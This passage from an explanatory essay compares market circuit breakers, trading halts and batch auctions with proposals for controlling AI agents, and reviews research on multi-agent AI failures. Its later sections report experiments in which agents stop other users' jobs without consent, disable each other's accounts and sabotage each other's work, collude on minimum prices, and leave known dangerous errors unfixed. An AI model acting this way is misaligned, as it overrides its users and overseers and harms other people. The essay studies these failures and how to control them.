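3. If buyers take all the shares offered at $38, or the sellers withdraw, within 15 seconds, normal trading continues.
4. Otherwise, all US exchanges pause trading in that share for five minutes. The exchange that lists it then restarts trading with an auction.

If such a price band had been in place on 6 May 2010, Accenture's shares would have stopped falling at about $38 instead of dropping to one cent, because stop-loss orders could not have reached the placeholder quotes.

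The bands limit how fast a price can move, but not how far. The reference price changes whenever the five-minute average moves by at least 1 percent. If the reference price drops from $40 to $39.50, the new band runs from about $37.53 to $41.48. A share that steadily lost 4 percent every five minutes would halve in about 85 minutes without touching its band. A check that compares each Amazon price only with the previous day's has the same weakness.

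Before price bands, exchanges relied more on cancelling trades afterwards. On 6 May 2010, they cancelled trades at least 60 percent away from the earlier price, a threshold they chose after the crash. Cancellations can hurt traders who buy when others will not. For example, if the earlier price was $40, a trader might buy 1,000 shares at $15 and sell them elsewhere at $30. The exchanges would cancel the purchase but not the sale, and the trader would have to buy 1,000 shares to deliver. At $40 each, this would turn a $15,000 profit into a $10,000 loss. Traders who expect such cancellations have a reason not to buy during the next crash. Price bands reduce this problem by preventing most of the trades that exchanges would otherwise cancel.

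### Paused shares and mispriced funds

The bands had their first severe test on the morning of 24 August 2015, when share prices fell sharply as the market opened after heavy losses in China. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses that day in 471 shares and funds, most of them exchange-traded funds. The S&P 500 fell about 5 percent at its lowest, but one large fund that tracked it, the iShares Core S&P 500 ETF, briefly traded 26 percent below its previous close.

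Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by trading one against the other, but they can't do this safely when they don't know what the shares are worth. If shares whose trading is paused make up a fifth of a fund, and each might reopen anywhere from 5 to 15 percent lower, the fund's value is uncertain by two percentage points. A dealer has to allow for that uncertainty and for the risk of being unable to sell the shares after buying the fund.

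Many shares also opened late that morning, which left dealers with even fewer reliable prices. Some funds were paused repeatedly, because a fund that reopened too low could hit its upper band as its price recovered. Pauses in one place made prices elsewhere less reliable, which led to more pauses.

The safeguards contributed to an interaction failure even though each pause followed its rule. Heavy selling and late openings also contributed, and it is hard to tell how much of the mispricing the pauses caused. Exchanges later changed how they set the bands at the opening and how they reopen shares after a pause.

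### Market-wide halts and the rush to sell

A *market-wide halt* stops trading in all shares, so dealers do not have to price a fund while some of its shares are paused. Under the current US rule, a halt depends on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from the previous day's close. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016, based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies.

| Size of the fall | United States, since 2013 | China, January 2016 |
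|---|---|---|
| 5% | No halt | 15-minute halt |
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Closed for the day |
| 13% | Second 15-minute halt | |
| 20% | Closed for the day | |

The first two US halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. Under the older rule, the first halt required a 10 percent fall in the Dow, so the Flash Crash did not trigger it. At its lowest that afternoon, the S&P 500 was down more than 8 percent, which would have triggered a halt under the current rule.

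China's rule took effect on 4 January. That afternoon the CSI 300 fell 5 percent, the market halted for 15 minutes, and within about six minutes of reopening the fall had reached 7 percent. On 7 January the market hit both thresholds within half an hour of opening, after about 14 minutes of actual trading. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Its spokesman said the rule had produced a "magnet effect", in which investors sell early because they expect a halt.

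The incentive is easy to calculate. An investor who plans to sell later should sell now if

chance of a halt before the sale × cost of being unable to sell > extra cost of selling now

If selling now costs an investor an extra 0.5 percent and being locked in by a trading halt until the next day costs 4 percent, the investor should sell once the chance of a halt exceeds 12.5 percent. Each sale lowers the price and makes a halt more likely, which gives the next investor a stronger reason to sell. If the halt lasts 15 minutes and being locked in costs only 0.4 percent, selling early always costs more than waiting. After China's first halt, everyone knew that a further fall of two percentage points would close the market for the day. The five-second pause in the Flash Crash gave traders little such reason to hurry.

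Theory supports this explanation. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed that traders may sell earlier when a halt is near, making the halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, investors cannot adjust their holdings during a halt, and prices are lower and more volatile with a circuit breaker than without one.

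The evidence from real markets is mixed. On 27 October 1997, New York's older rule halted trading once and then closed the market about 25 minutes after it reopened. Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) found that traders sped up their trading before the closure. Cho and colleagues (2003) studied daily price limits in Taiwan and found that prices clearly accelerated towards the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they accelerated towards the lower one. A basic difficulty in such studies is that a price close to a limit has usually been moving fast already.

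In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) compared US shares that had the new trading pauses with shares that did not yet have them. Traders behaved differently when they expected a pause. Pauses broke short-term price trends and helped traders find a price, but volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased afterwards. A pause may therefore stop a runaway fall in prices without calming the market.

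China's circuit breaker cannot explain all the selling that month. The CSI 300 rose about 2 percent on the first day without it, but fell 5 percent on the next trading day. In the United States, the first threshold triggered a halt on four days in March 2020, early in the Covid-19 panic. The S&P 500 closed 12 percent down on one of those days, but never reached the second threshold. This is some evidence that short halts and wide gaps between thresholds reduce the rush to sell, although the two markets differed in many other ways.

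### Auctions instead of races

A halt interrupts trading after prices have fallen, whereas *frequent batch auctions* change how every trade works. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed them in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. Most exchanges match orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price.

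A dealer might be offering 200 shares at $100.10 when a jump in stock-index futures raises their value to $100.30. The dealer tries to cancel the offer while nine equally fast firms try to buy the shares. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so the dealer has a one-in-ten chance of cancelling in time. Otherwise it loses 20 cents a share, or $40. Its expected loss is $36 even though everyone saw the news at the same time, and it has to recover such losses by charging other customers more.

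Batch auctions reduce this loss in two ways. If auctions take place every tenth of a second and a rival is 100 microseconds faster than the dealer, the rival's advantage matters only when the news arrives in the last thousandth of the interval. Even then, buyers who want the same shares have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards $100.30. Being first no longer earns the 20 cents, so firms have much less reason to pay for a little more speed.

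The rewards for speed are large. Budish and colleagues estimated that price differences between E-minis and the fund SPY were worth about $75 million a year to fast traders. The typical opportunity shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit per opportunity hardly changed. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) used London Stock Exchange records that included failed attempts to trade or cancel. It found about one race a minute in each large company's shares, and these races accounted for around a fifth of trading volume.

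Batch auctions would reduce the incentive to sell to the last buyers just before slower traders can, as the fast traders did in the Flash Crash. But they would not create buyers where there are none or change the loop gain. With ten auctions a second, two programs that together multiplied a price by 1.268 after each auction would double it in about three-tenths of a second. A longer interval between auctions would leave more time to respond, but investors would have to wait longer to trade.

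Adoption of batch auctions has been limited, partly because exchanges earn money by selling fast connections and data, which would be worth less if traders were not racing to act first. An exchange that switched alone might also lose customers to rivals that still traded continuously. Taiwan's stock exchange, which had matched orders every five seconds, moved to continuous trading in March 2020.

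### Proposals for AI agents

Breeden mentioned market-wide kill switches in June 2026 and said that the Bank of England's simulations of herding could help to explore them, but the Bank has not published a design. She also doubted that people could realistically approve every action by an agent, which makes automatic limits more important.

Breeden also suggested that agents' goals might include public policy objectives. For example, an agent could sell more slowly when the order book has few buy offers, much as Internet senders slow down when packets are lost. As with the "faster TCP", however, a firm could gain by switching this feature off and selling before the others.

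The Bank of England's AI Consortium is a discussion group of financial firms, technology companies and academics. In its February minutes (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026), members noted that agents may act too quickly for existing kill switches and circuit breakers. Some worried that a switch meant to stop one system could also block payments. Others asked whether AI poses new risks compared with older trading algorithms. These are members' views and do not indicate future policy.

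A circuit breaker can act within moments, as the one in Chicago did in 2010, so speed alone does not rule one out. Deciding when to stop and whom to stop may be harder. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June, members wanted supervisors to ask whether the wider system could observe, test and contain agents, as well as whether each firm could use them safely. They distinguished a sudden supplier outage from errors that spread slowly and become visible only when someone compares several firms. A kill switch is of little use against these slow errors without that comparison.

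A switch that stopped only AI agents could also make selling harder. Suppose sellers offer 100 shares a minute and buyers want 70. If agents account for 60 of the shares offered and 50 of the shares wanted, stopping them leaves 40 shares for sale and buyers for only 20. The proportion of offered shares that find a buyer falls from 70 percent to 50 percent. Halting trading for everyone avoids this imbalance but also stops useful trades.

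To target agents based on one faulty model, an exchange would also need to know which orders came from that model. European rules require exchanges to record a code for the algorithm behind an order. Each trading firm chooses its own codes, so an exchange cannot tell from them whether two firms' algorithms depend on the same AI model.

Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, made a broader case for intervention in an essay on 30 September 2026. His first step was testing, although *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) described the essay as a call for a kill switch. *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026) reports that he wanted rigorous tests of the most advanced models before and after deployment, so that intervention would be "both possible and effective". He was especially concerned about models that improve themselves.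 *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise* (Lyon, 2026) adds that he wanted regulators and policymakers to agree on how to test and intervene in such models.

Bailey did not think formal regulation was the right place to start. According to *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026), he expected that regulators could gradually turn the test results into standards for the financial system. Testing models one at a time could reveal dangerous behaviour or weak controls, but it would miss a sell-off that happens only when many agents react to one another. The Bank's multi-agent simulations are better suited to that problem.

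In September, the British government rejected calls for a general off switch for AI, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. A market-wide switch would be narrower and could build on powers that exchanges already have.

### Markets that nobody can halt

An exchange can halt trading on its own market because all orders there pass through its computers. But the 2010 pause in Chicago did not stop share trading in New York, and US exchanges needed a joint plan to pause trading in a share on all of them.

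Currency trading is harder to halt, because banks and investors trade directly with one another and on many separate platforms. On 7 October 2016, early in the Asian trading day, the pound fell about 9 percent against the dollar within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The Chicago exchange paused its futures on the pound, but nobody could pause the much larger currency market. In its 2017 report, the BIS suggested that the pause may have made the disruption worse, because some dealers relied on futures prices and withdrew when they could no longer see them.

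Outside financial markets, control is often split in the same way. Amazon can reject a price on its own site but not on a competitor's, although one pricing program may serve sellers on both. A company that provides an AI model can cut off its customers' access, but this would also stop services that played no part in the failure. It also cannot switch off copies that other firms run on their own computers.

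Regulators can sometimes act through suppliers. Britain has a regime for overseeing critical technology suppliers to the financial system, but in April 2026 the Treasury had not chosen any companies for it. Insurance Journal reported that the Treasury expected to make its first decisions by the end of the year. Overseeing a supplier may reduce shared faults and outages, but it does not give anyone a way to halt all the agents that use the supplier's model.

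A bank can stop withdrawals from its own savings accounts, but no single operator can safely stop every agent from moving money, because people and businesses still have to make payments. If customers' agents predict that one bank will stop withdrawals, they have a reason to move the money first, just as investors in China had a reason to sell before the market closed.

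## What the market cases predict for ecosystems of narrow AI

Some researchers hope to make advanced AI safer by building it from many limited parts. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) develops this idea in detail and calls it Comprehensive AI Services. Much of the earlier work on AI safety had focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), pictured as a single agent that can do almost any task, improves itself and pursues its own goals. Drexler argued that AI could provide the same abilities without such an agent. Developers would build separate services for tasks such as translation, driving, engineering design and the development of new services.

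Drexler expected this to be safer for several reasons. Developers can test each service separately, whereas an agent with its own goals might perform the same function well only to pass the test. They can reuse parts that have worked elsewhere, and limit what information a service receives and how much it retains. Services can also check each other's work if they are diverse enough to be independent.

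Another of his reasons conflicts with this diversity, because it depends on copies of one service pooling their experience, as self-driving cars do when their maker collects data from the whole fleet. A million copies gather experience a million times as fast as one. If the developer promptly corrects each new error, any particular copy has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of encountering it. But an update sent to every copy can also introduce a new fault in all of them. Shared software spread a fault in this way among the shops that used RepricerExpress, when it cut many of their prices to a penny.

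Drexler warned that even safe services, once linked, might begin to behave like a risky agent that nobody had designed, and he asked for more research on how to avoid this. The market cases add a simpler problem. The programs in the Flash Crash did a lot of damage together without behaving like a single agent with a goal.

### Whether the services would stay separate

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, saw a dilemma in Drexler's plan. Powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, and weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single general agent. Many tasks do not divide neatly. Ngo gave his own essay as an example, because he had to keep his overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind while writing each part. Different tasks also draw on the same abilities, so it may be cheaper to build one system that has them all.

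Something would also have to choose and combine the services for each new job. Ngo argued that a system capable of this would need to understand the world broadly and carry out long plans, and that it could use the services to pursue its own goals. Firms would have reason to remove people from the process. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI system's advice or how another carries it out, the firm might put an automated system in charge and tell it to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

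Ngo still thought superintelligent services were significantly less likely than a superintelligent agent to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He preferred research on the agent because there was more risk to reduce. For example, cutting a 50 percent risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, which is more than the 4.5 points removed by cutting a 5 percent risk by nine-tenths.

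Developments since 2019 support part of each view. Companies sell AI as services, as Drexler expected, but many of these services now run on a few general models. An agent that handles refunds is narrow because its owner gave it narrow instructions and permissions, though the model behind it could do many other jobs.

### Automated firms with nobody at fault

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, described how humanity could die out because of AI although no single person or machine was the cause. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that continues in much the same way whichever participants carry out its parts. Wars and economies are Critch's familiar examples. In one of his stories, the process is competition among automated firms:

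1. Firms with automated management negotiate and build faster than their rivals.
2. These firms trade more and more with one another, in materials, construction and electricity, until together they can operate without any other firms.
3. Each board finds that regular meetings with its automated chief executive slow the firm down, so it lets the system act without them. Every board would prefer all firms to keep the meetings, but none wants to be the only one that does.
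4. The firms gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critics of the story asked when an automated executive that did what its owners wanted would start to harm them. A firm run by such an executive could compete just as hard and still spend its profits as the shareholders wished. The executive could also warn the board about where competition was leading. If so, the story works only if some individual systems are misaligned, meaning that they don't do what their owners want, and the remedy is to fix those systems.

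Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that many small concessions add up. If each of 10,000 concessions preserves 99.99 percent of the owners' control, only about 37 percent remains. This calculation assumes that the losses multiply and that the owners never regain control. Critch also stressed that the boards fail to bargain with one another, which better-aligned executives would not automatically fix.

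The market cases support the third step better than the fourth. Competition can reward behaviour that is bad for the group, as it did when the quantitative funds of 2007 borrowed more. But the owners could switch their programs off, though Knight took 45 minutes to do it. None of the cases shows competition gradually taking that power away from them, so the fourth step remains hypothetical.

### One agent for each user

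Experiments now test a milder version of the same problem, in which AI agents act for different people who share a scarce resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user with a separate agent for each user in 77 scenarios. The separate agents could usually message each other.

In one scenario, four researchers had 92 computing jobs to run overnight. The jobs needed 288 million tokens, the small pieces of text used to measure a language model's work, but the researchers shared a budget of 100 million. Each researcher told an agent about deadlines and consequences, and the agents had to work out which jobs mattered most. In other scenarios, programmers had to get changes through a queue before a deadline, and urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic.

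| What the users shared | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Queue for software changes | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Clinic calendar | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

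The percentages for the budget and the queue compare the value of the completed work with the best possible result. The percentages for the clinic are the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

Larger groups did worse with the computing budget, partly because many agents never did anything. Among agents based on GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, the share that took any action fell from 82 percent in groups of four to 25 percent in groups of sixteen. The OpenAI agents and those based on Alibaba's Qwen also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Runs where this happened usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so the group gained at the expense of some of its members.

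In a fourth setting, personal assistants placed a group food order or booked a trip. One user had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did. In almost every team run, somebody sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of those runs that agent placed the order before the message reached it.

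Paliskara and colleagues then changed the ordering system so that an agent could not complete an order while it had unread messages. When they reran failed cases with this check, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent without it. Giving one agent the sole right to place the order made almost no difference.

These results are only partly interaction failures. An agent that does nothing all night is a faulty component, because it has failed its own user. The order that went out too early fits the definition better, because one agent had sent a message and the ordering system let another agent's order through before that message had any effect. The single agent also had an advantage, because it knew what every user wanted. The comparison is still fair as a model of a market, where dividing control among owners also divides the information.

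Some failures had simpler remedies. In the clinic scenario, telling the Opus 5 team not to put off urgent patients and to act on what other callers said raised its score from 71 to 95 percent, above the single agent's 84 percent. The single agent had not received these instructions, so the result does not show that teams are better. Every scenario also made something scarce, so the results cannot show how often separate agents cause trouble in ordinary use.

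### Buyers and sellers that both use agents

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which agents acted for customers on one side and for restaurants or building contractors on the other. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. An agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one. Its success depended on this formula:

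customer's benefit = value of the order × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the offer includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items, so if they cost $20 on average, a complete order is worth $40. A complete order at $23 then gives the customer a benefit of $17, and one at $18 gives $22. An incomplete order at $18 leaves the customer $18 worse off.

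When the agents received the three best matches for their request, some models came close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the list of results was longer. With 100 results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4 percent for GPT-4o, 44 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.

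The agents also strongly favoured the first offer to arrive. They accepted it 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and almost never accepted the third. A restaurant could therefore win an order at $23 by answering sooner than a rival charging $18. Bansal and colleagues estimated that being first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, and warned that businesses might invest in faster replies instead of better offers. Dealers on stock exchanges already spend heavily on speed for a similar reason.

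A platform could try the remedy that economists proposed for exchanges, which is to collect offers for a short time and then show them together. This might work, because the better models chose about evenly among identical businesses in a list of search results. It would need testing, since a list of offers differs from a list of businesses.

Every model that Bansal and colleagues tested favoured the first offer, so mixing agents from different companies would not have cancelled out the bias. Much stronger models have since replaced these 2025 ones, so the bias may be larger or smaller today.

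### Agents that make the same choice

Agents based on the same model often make the same choice without being told to. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that began building a game at the same time. Eighteen of them gave their separate versions of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents were free to build anything impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program.

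Identical choices do more harm when the agents share something limited. Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system that could handle only a few at a time. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote scripts that requested a place up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. The Internet's congestion collapses in 1986 had much the same cause, although those senders were following a standard protocol, while the agents came up with the harmful rule themselves.

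*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested a very simple way to make agents differ. Nine agents saw the same record, and each chose where to send its requests. Each group could complete up to eight jobs. With OpenAI's Sol, groups completed 6.0 jobs on average. The average fell to 5.1 when every agent also received the same number, but rose to 7.3 when each received a different number. The overall share of requests for the most popular option hardly changed, so the different numbers seem to have helped by spreading requests more evenly within each group.

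This remedy does not need a central authority, since separate owners could each add a random number to their agent's instructions. It also worked with Google's Gemini, but with Anthropic's Haiku every agent chose the same option whatever number it received.

Agents with conflicting instructions can do another kind of harm. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and did not tell them about one another. The agents assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's work. Most runs with two older Claude models either ended with one agent locking out the others or reached the four-hour limit. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked out the others.

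The owners in this experiment gave incompatible orders, so some conflict was inevitable, but none of them ordered sabotage. A pricing program can only set prices, whereas these agents had full control of a computer even though their tasks were narrow.

### A team with one designer

When one company runs all the agents, it can test them together and assign responsibilities. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that a team can still make more dangerous choices than a single agent based on the same model. In their teams, a manager divided a task into eight parts and gave one to each of eight programmers.

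In the first task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked the program to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. The average cost would then be at least

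(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between the two goals. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

The teams tested the finished program less often and found its dangerous errors less often. When they found one, they were less likely to fix it, because each agent tended to keep to its own part. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the average gap. No agent was assigned to make the whole program safe, so each could complete its part correctly and the program could still be unsafe.

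Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. The best remedy combined written safety requirements with one programmer in charge of safety who could change any part of the program. This remedy requires someone with authority over the whole team, and separately owned programs have no one in that position.

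The results differed in a second task, so findings from one test may not generalise. When the agents built a program to recommend news articles, the gap between team and single agent was only 3 points for Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap in the sepsis task, and 12 to 17 points for the other models. Lack of responsibility also explained the gap less clearly. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and much of the other evidence on groups of agents also comes from Anthropic or its fellowship programme.

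### Which risks have evidence

Surveys of this field name more kinds of risk than anyone has tested. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, according to a summary by Srinivasan and colleagues, and all three of these broad types have now appeared in experiments. The shared computing budget is an example of miscoordination, the three agents rewriting one program came into conflict, and the language models that set high prices are evidence of collusion. These experiments show that such failures are possible, but not how common or serious they will be when millions of people use agents.

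Darius and colleagues rely mainly on existing literature and two invented scenarios. In the first, AI agents help to run an electricity grid and trade power. The scenario includes herding and tacit collusion, for which there is evidence from other markets, along with chaotic price movements and communication methods that the agents develop themselves. In the second, agents that deal with social welfare gradually begin to score people, although nobody designed them to. This scoring is a good example of harm that could build up slowly without a crash, but it rests on the scenario alone. Bansal and colleagues also cite work by Tomašev and colleagues (2025) on the possible benefits and risks of different designs for agent markets, and describe that work as conceptual.

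### How far trading programs resemble AI agents

The market cases remain the best record of what separately owned programs have done outside a laboratory. How well they predict the behavior of AI agents depends on the feature in question.

| Feature | Trading and pricing programs | AI agents in other settings | Market cases as a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Over 1,900 contracts a second at the worst moment of the Flash Crash | Often seconds or minutes per decision | Worse, because people may have more time to react |
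| Tightness of coupling | Arbitrage links prices within moments | Strong around a shared queue or budget, weaker elsewhere | Better for shared queues and budgets, worse for loosely linked work |
| Similarity of design | Different firms' programs, sometimes with the same rule | Many agents on a few models | Better, and they may understate the danger |
| Ability to notice an absurd result | Only through checks that someone built in | Often present, but agents may not act on it | Worse for absurd results, better for plausible ones |
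| Ability to communicate | Mostly through prices and orders | In ordinary language | Worse, because messages can prevent harm or make it easier |
| Reversibility of harm | Prices can recover and exchanges can cancel trades | Ranges from a file that can be restored to a missed medical deadline | Worse, because they understate lasting harm |
| Whether anyone can halt the environment | An exchange can halt its own market | Often only one platform at a time | Worse, because they overstate the available control |

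A slow failure is easier to stop only if someone is monitoring the system. The price of the fly book rose for about ten days, which gave both sellers plenty of time to notice. Agents can also write scripts that act much faster than the agents themselves, as they did when they flooded the job queue.

A general model would probably recognise $23 million as an absurd price for a textbook. But recognising a problem does not guarantee action. In the clinic experiment, the facts about many urgent patients arrived over several calls. In 57 percent of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed such a patient, the agent responsible had all the facts when it last acted. The teams that built the sepsis program sometimes saw its errors and did not correct them. Many bad outcomes also look normal, such as a price that is 10 percent too high.

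Messages between agents have mixed effects. They helped Mythos 5 agents agree on a truce. But when Anthropic gave competing sellers a private channel, the sellers agreed on minimum prices by the third round. At the clinic, for every model but one, teams that could not send messages did as well as or better than teams that could. The teams without messages still had shared patient notes, which may have been a better way to pass on information.

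Harm outside markets is often harder to undo. Correcting a calendar the next day cannot reverse a missed deadline for urgent treatment. Even in the pricing cases, Amazon could cancel orders priced at a penny only before the goods left the warehouse.

The experiments make control look easier than it often is, because one research team ran each environment. Paliskara and colleagues could block orders until agents had read their messages because every order passed through one system. The Australian Department of Industry's *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026) distinguishes agents with a locked-down scope from general-purpose agents under polycentric governance, where several authorities each control a part. If an agent books a flight on one site, pays through another and changes a calendar on a third, each operator can stop only its own step.

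### Why the markets recovered

The main objection to treating these cases as warnings is that the crashes were brief. The E-mini regained nearly all its losses within about 20 minutes of the pause, and the prices that Knight distorted returned to normal in a day. Disturbances caused by AI agents might also correct themselves. Looking at what ended each market disturbance helps to judge how likely that is.

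Traders could make money by helping to end the Flash Crash. A trader who bought one E-mini contract at 1,056.75 just after the exchange's trading pause and sold it at 1,123.75 at 3:06 made 67 index points, or $3,350. Buyers could also roughly estimate the contract's value from the prices of the previous few days and the lack of news that could explain the fall. The large seller had only 75,000 contracts to sell, so its selling had to end. The pause may also have helped.

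The flooded job queue had no equivalent of the bargain hunter. If one agent stopped sending requests, the queue would be slightly shorter for everyone else, but that agent's own user would probably wait longer. Nor would the scripts run out of requests the way the fund ran out of contracts. Recovery would depend on someone with authority over the queue stepping in, or on an agreement that all the agents kept. The same applies to a shared computing budget, where an agent doesn't help its own user by giving up tokens to a more important job.

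Some firms also did not recover when the market did. Knight needed a rescue, and any quantitative fund that closed its positions just before the rebound of August 2007 was left with its losses.

The objection also applies only to crashes. When pricing programs settle at high prices, those prices can persist because the sellers are content and the customers may not know that a lower price was possible. The petrol stations whose margins rose with pricing software had no obvious reason to stop using it. Agents could likewise divide a budget badly every night without anyone noticing, since each user sees only that some jobs did not finish.

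The objection is therefore strongest for markets with independent buyers, a rough idea of the right price and an operator that can pause trading. AI agents that trade shares on an exchange would usually have all three. Many agents that share calendars, code or computing time would lack the first two, and might also lack an operator that can pause them.

### Fixed rules, learning programs and general models

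The forecast also depends on the kind of system doing the narrow job. Fixed rules are the easiest to predict, because they were behind most of the market failures. Anyone who knew the booksellers' two multipliers could have calculated the whole price spiral in advance. A fixed rule also repeats its mistake, as the fly book's price suggests, since it rose again after the reset. For such systems, the market cases predict runaway loops, simultaneous selling and old code that keeps running. Simple price and size limits should prevent much of the damage.

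Narrow learning systems, such as the Q-learning programs that set prices, are harder to predict from their code because their behaviour depends on which other systems they trained with. Testing them against one set of rivals may therefore reveal little about how they will behave against another, and further learning can make old test results useless. The evidence suggests that they are more likely to produce lasting outcomes that benefit their owners at other people's expense than sudden spikes, and limits on extreme prices would miss most of these lasting outcomes.

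The market cases are least reliable for predicting how general models will behave in narrow jobs. A small change in instructions can change how such a model sets prices. The sepsis and news tasks show that results from one job may not carry over to another, even when the model and team structure stay the same. The larger number of truces with Mythos 5 suggests that some failures may also become rarer as models improve, whereas a fixed rule stays the same unless someone rewrites it.

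General models also weaken the original argument for narrowness. A narrow translation system can't do anything except translate, but a general model used for translation is limited mainly by its permissions. If those permissions are too broad, it can take actions its owner never considered, as the agents that sabotaged one another did. Drexler's advice to restrict what each service can receive and retain therefore matters more for these systems, but an owner now has to impose the restrictions deliberately.

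In practice the three kinds mix, because general models can write fixed rules. If a shopkeeper asks an agent to keep a book slightly cheaper than its nearest competitor, the agent may write a short script that multiplies the competitor's price by 0.9983 every morning. The agent might well notice a price of $23 million, but the script would keep running unless the agent or the shopkeeper had added a limit.
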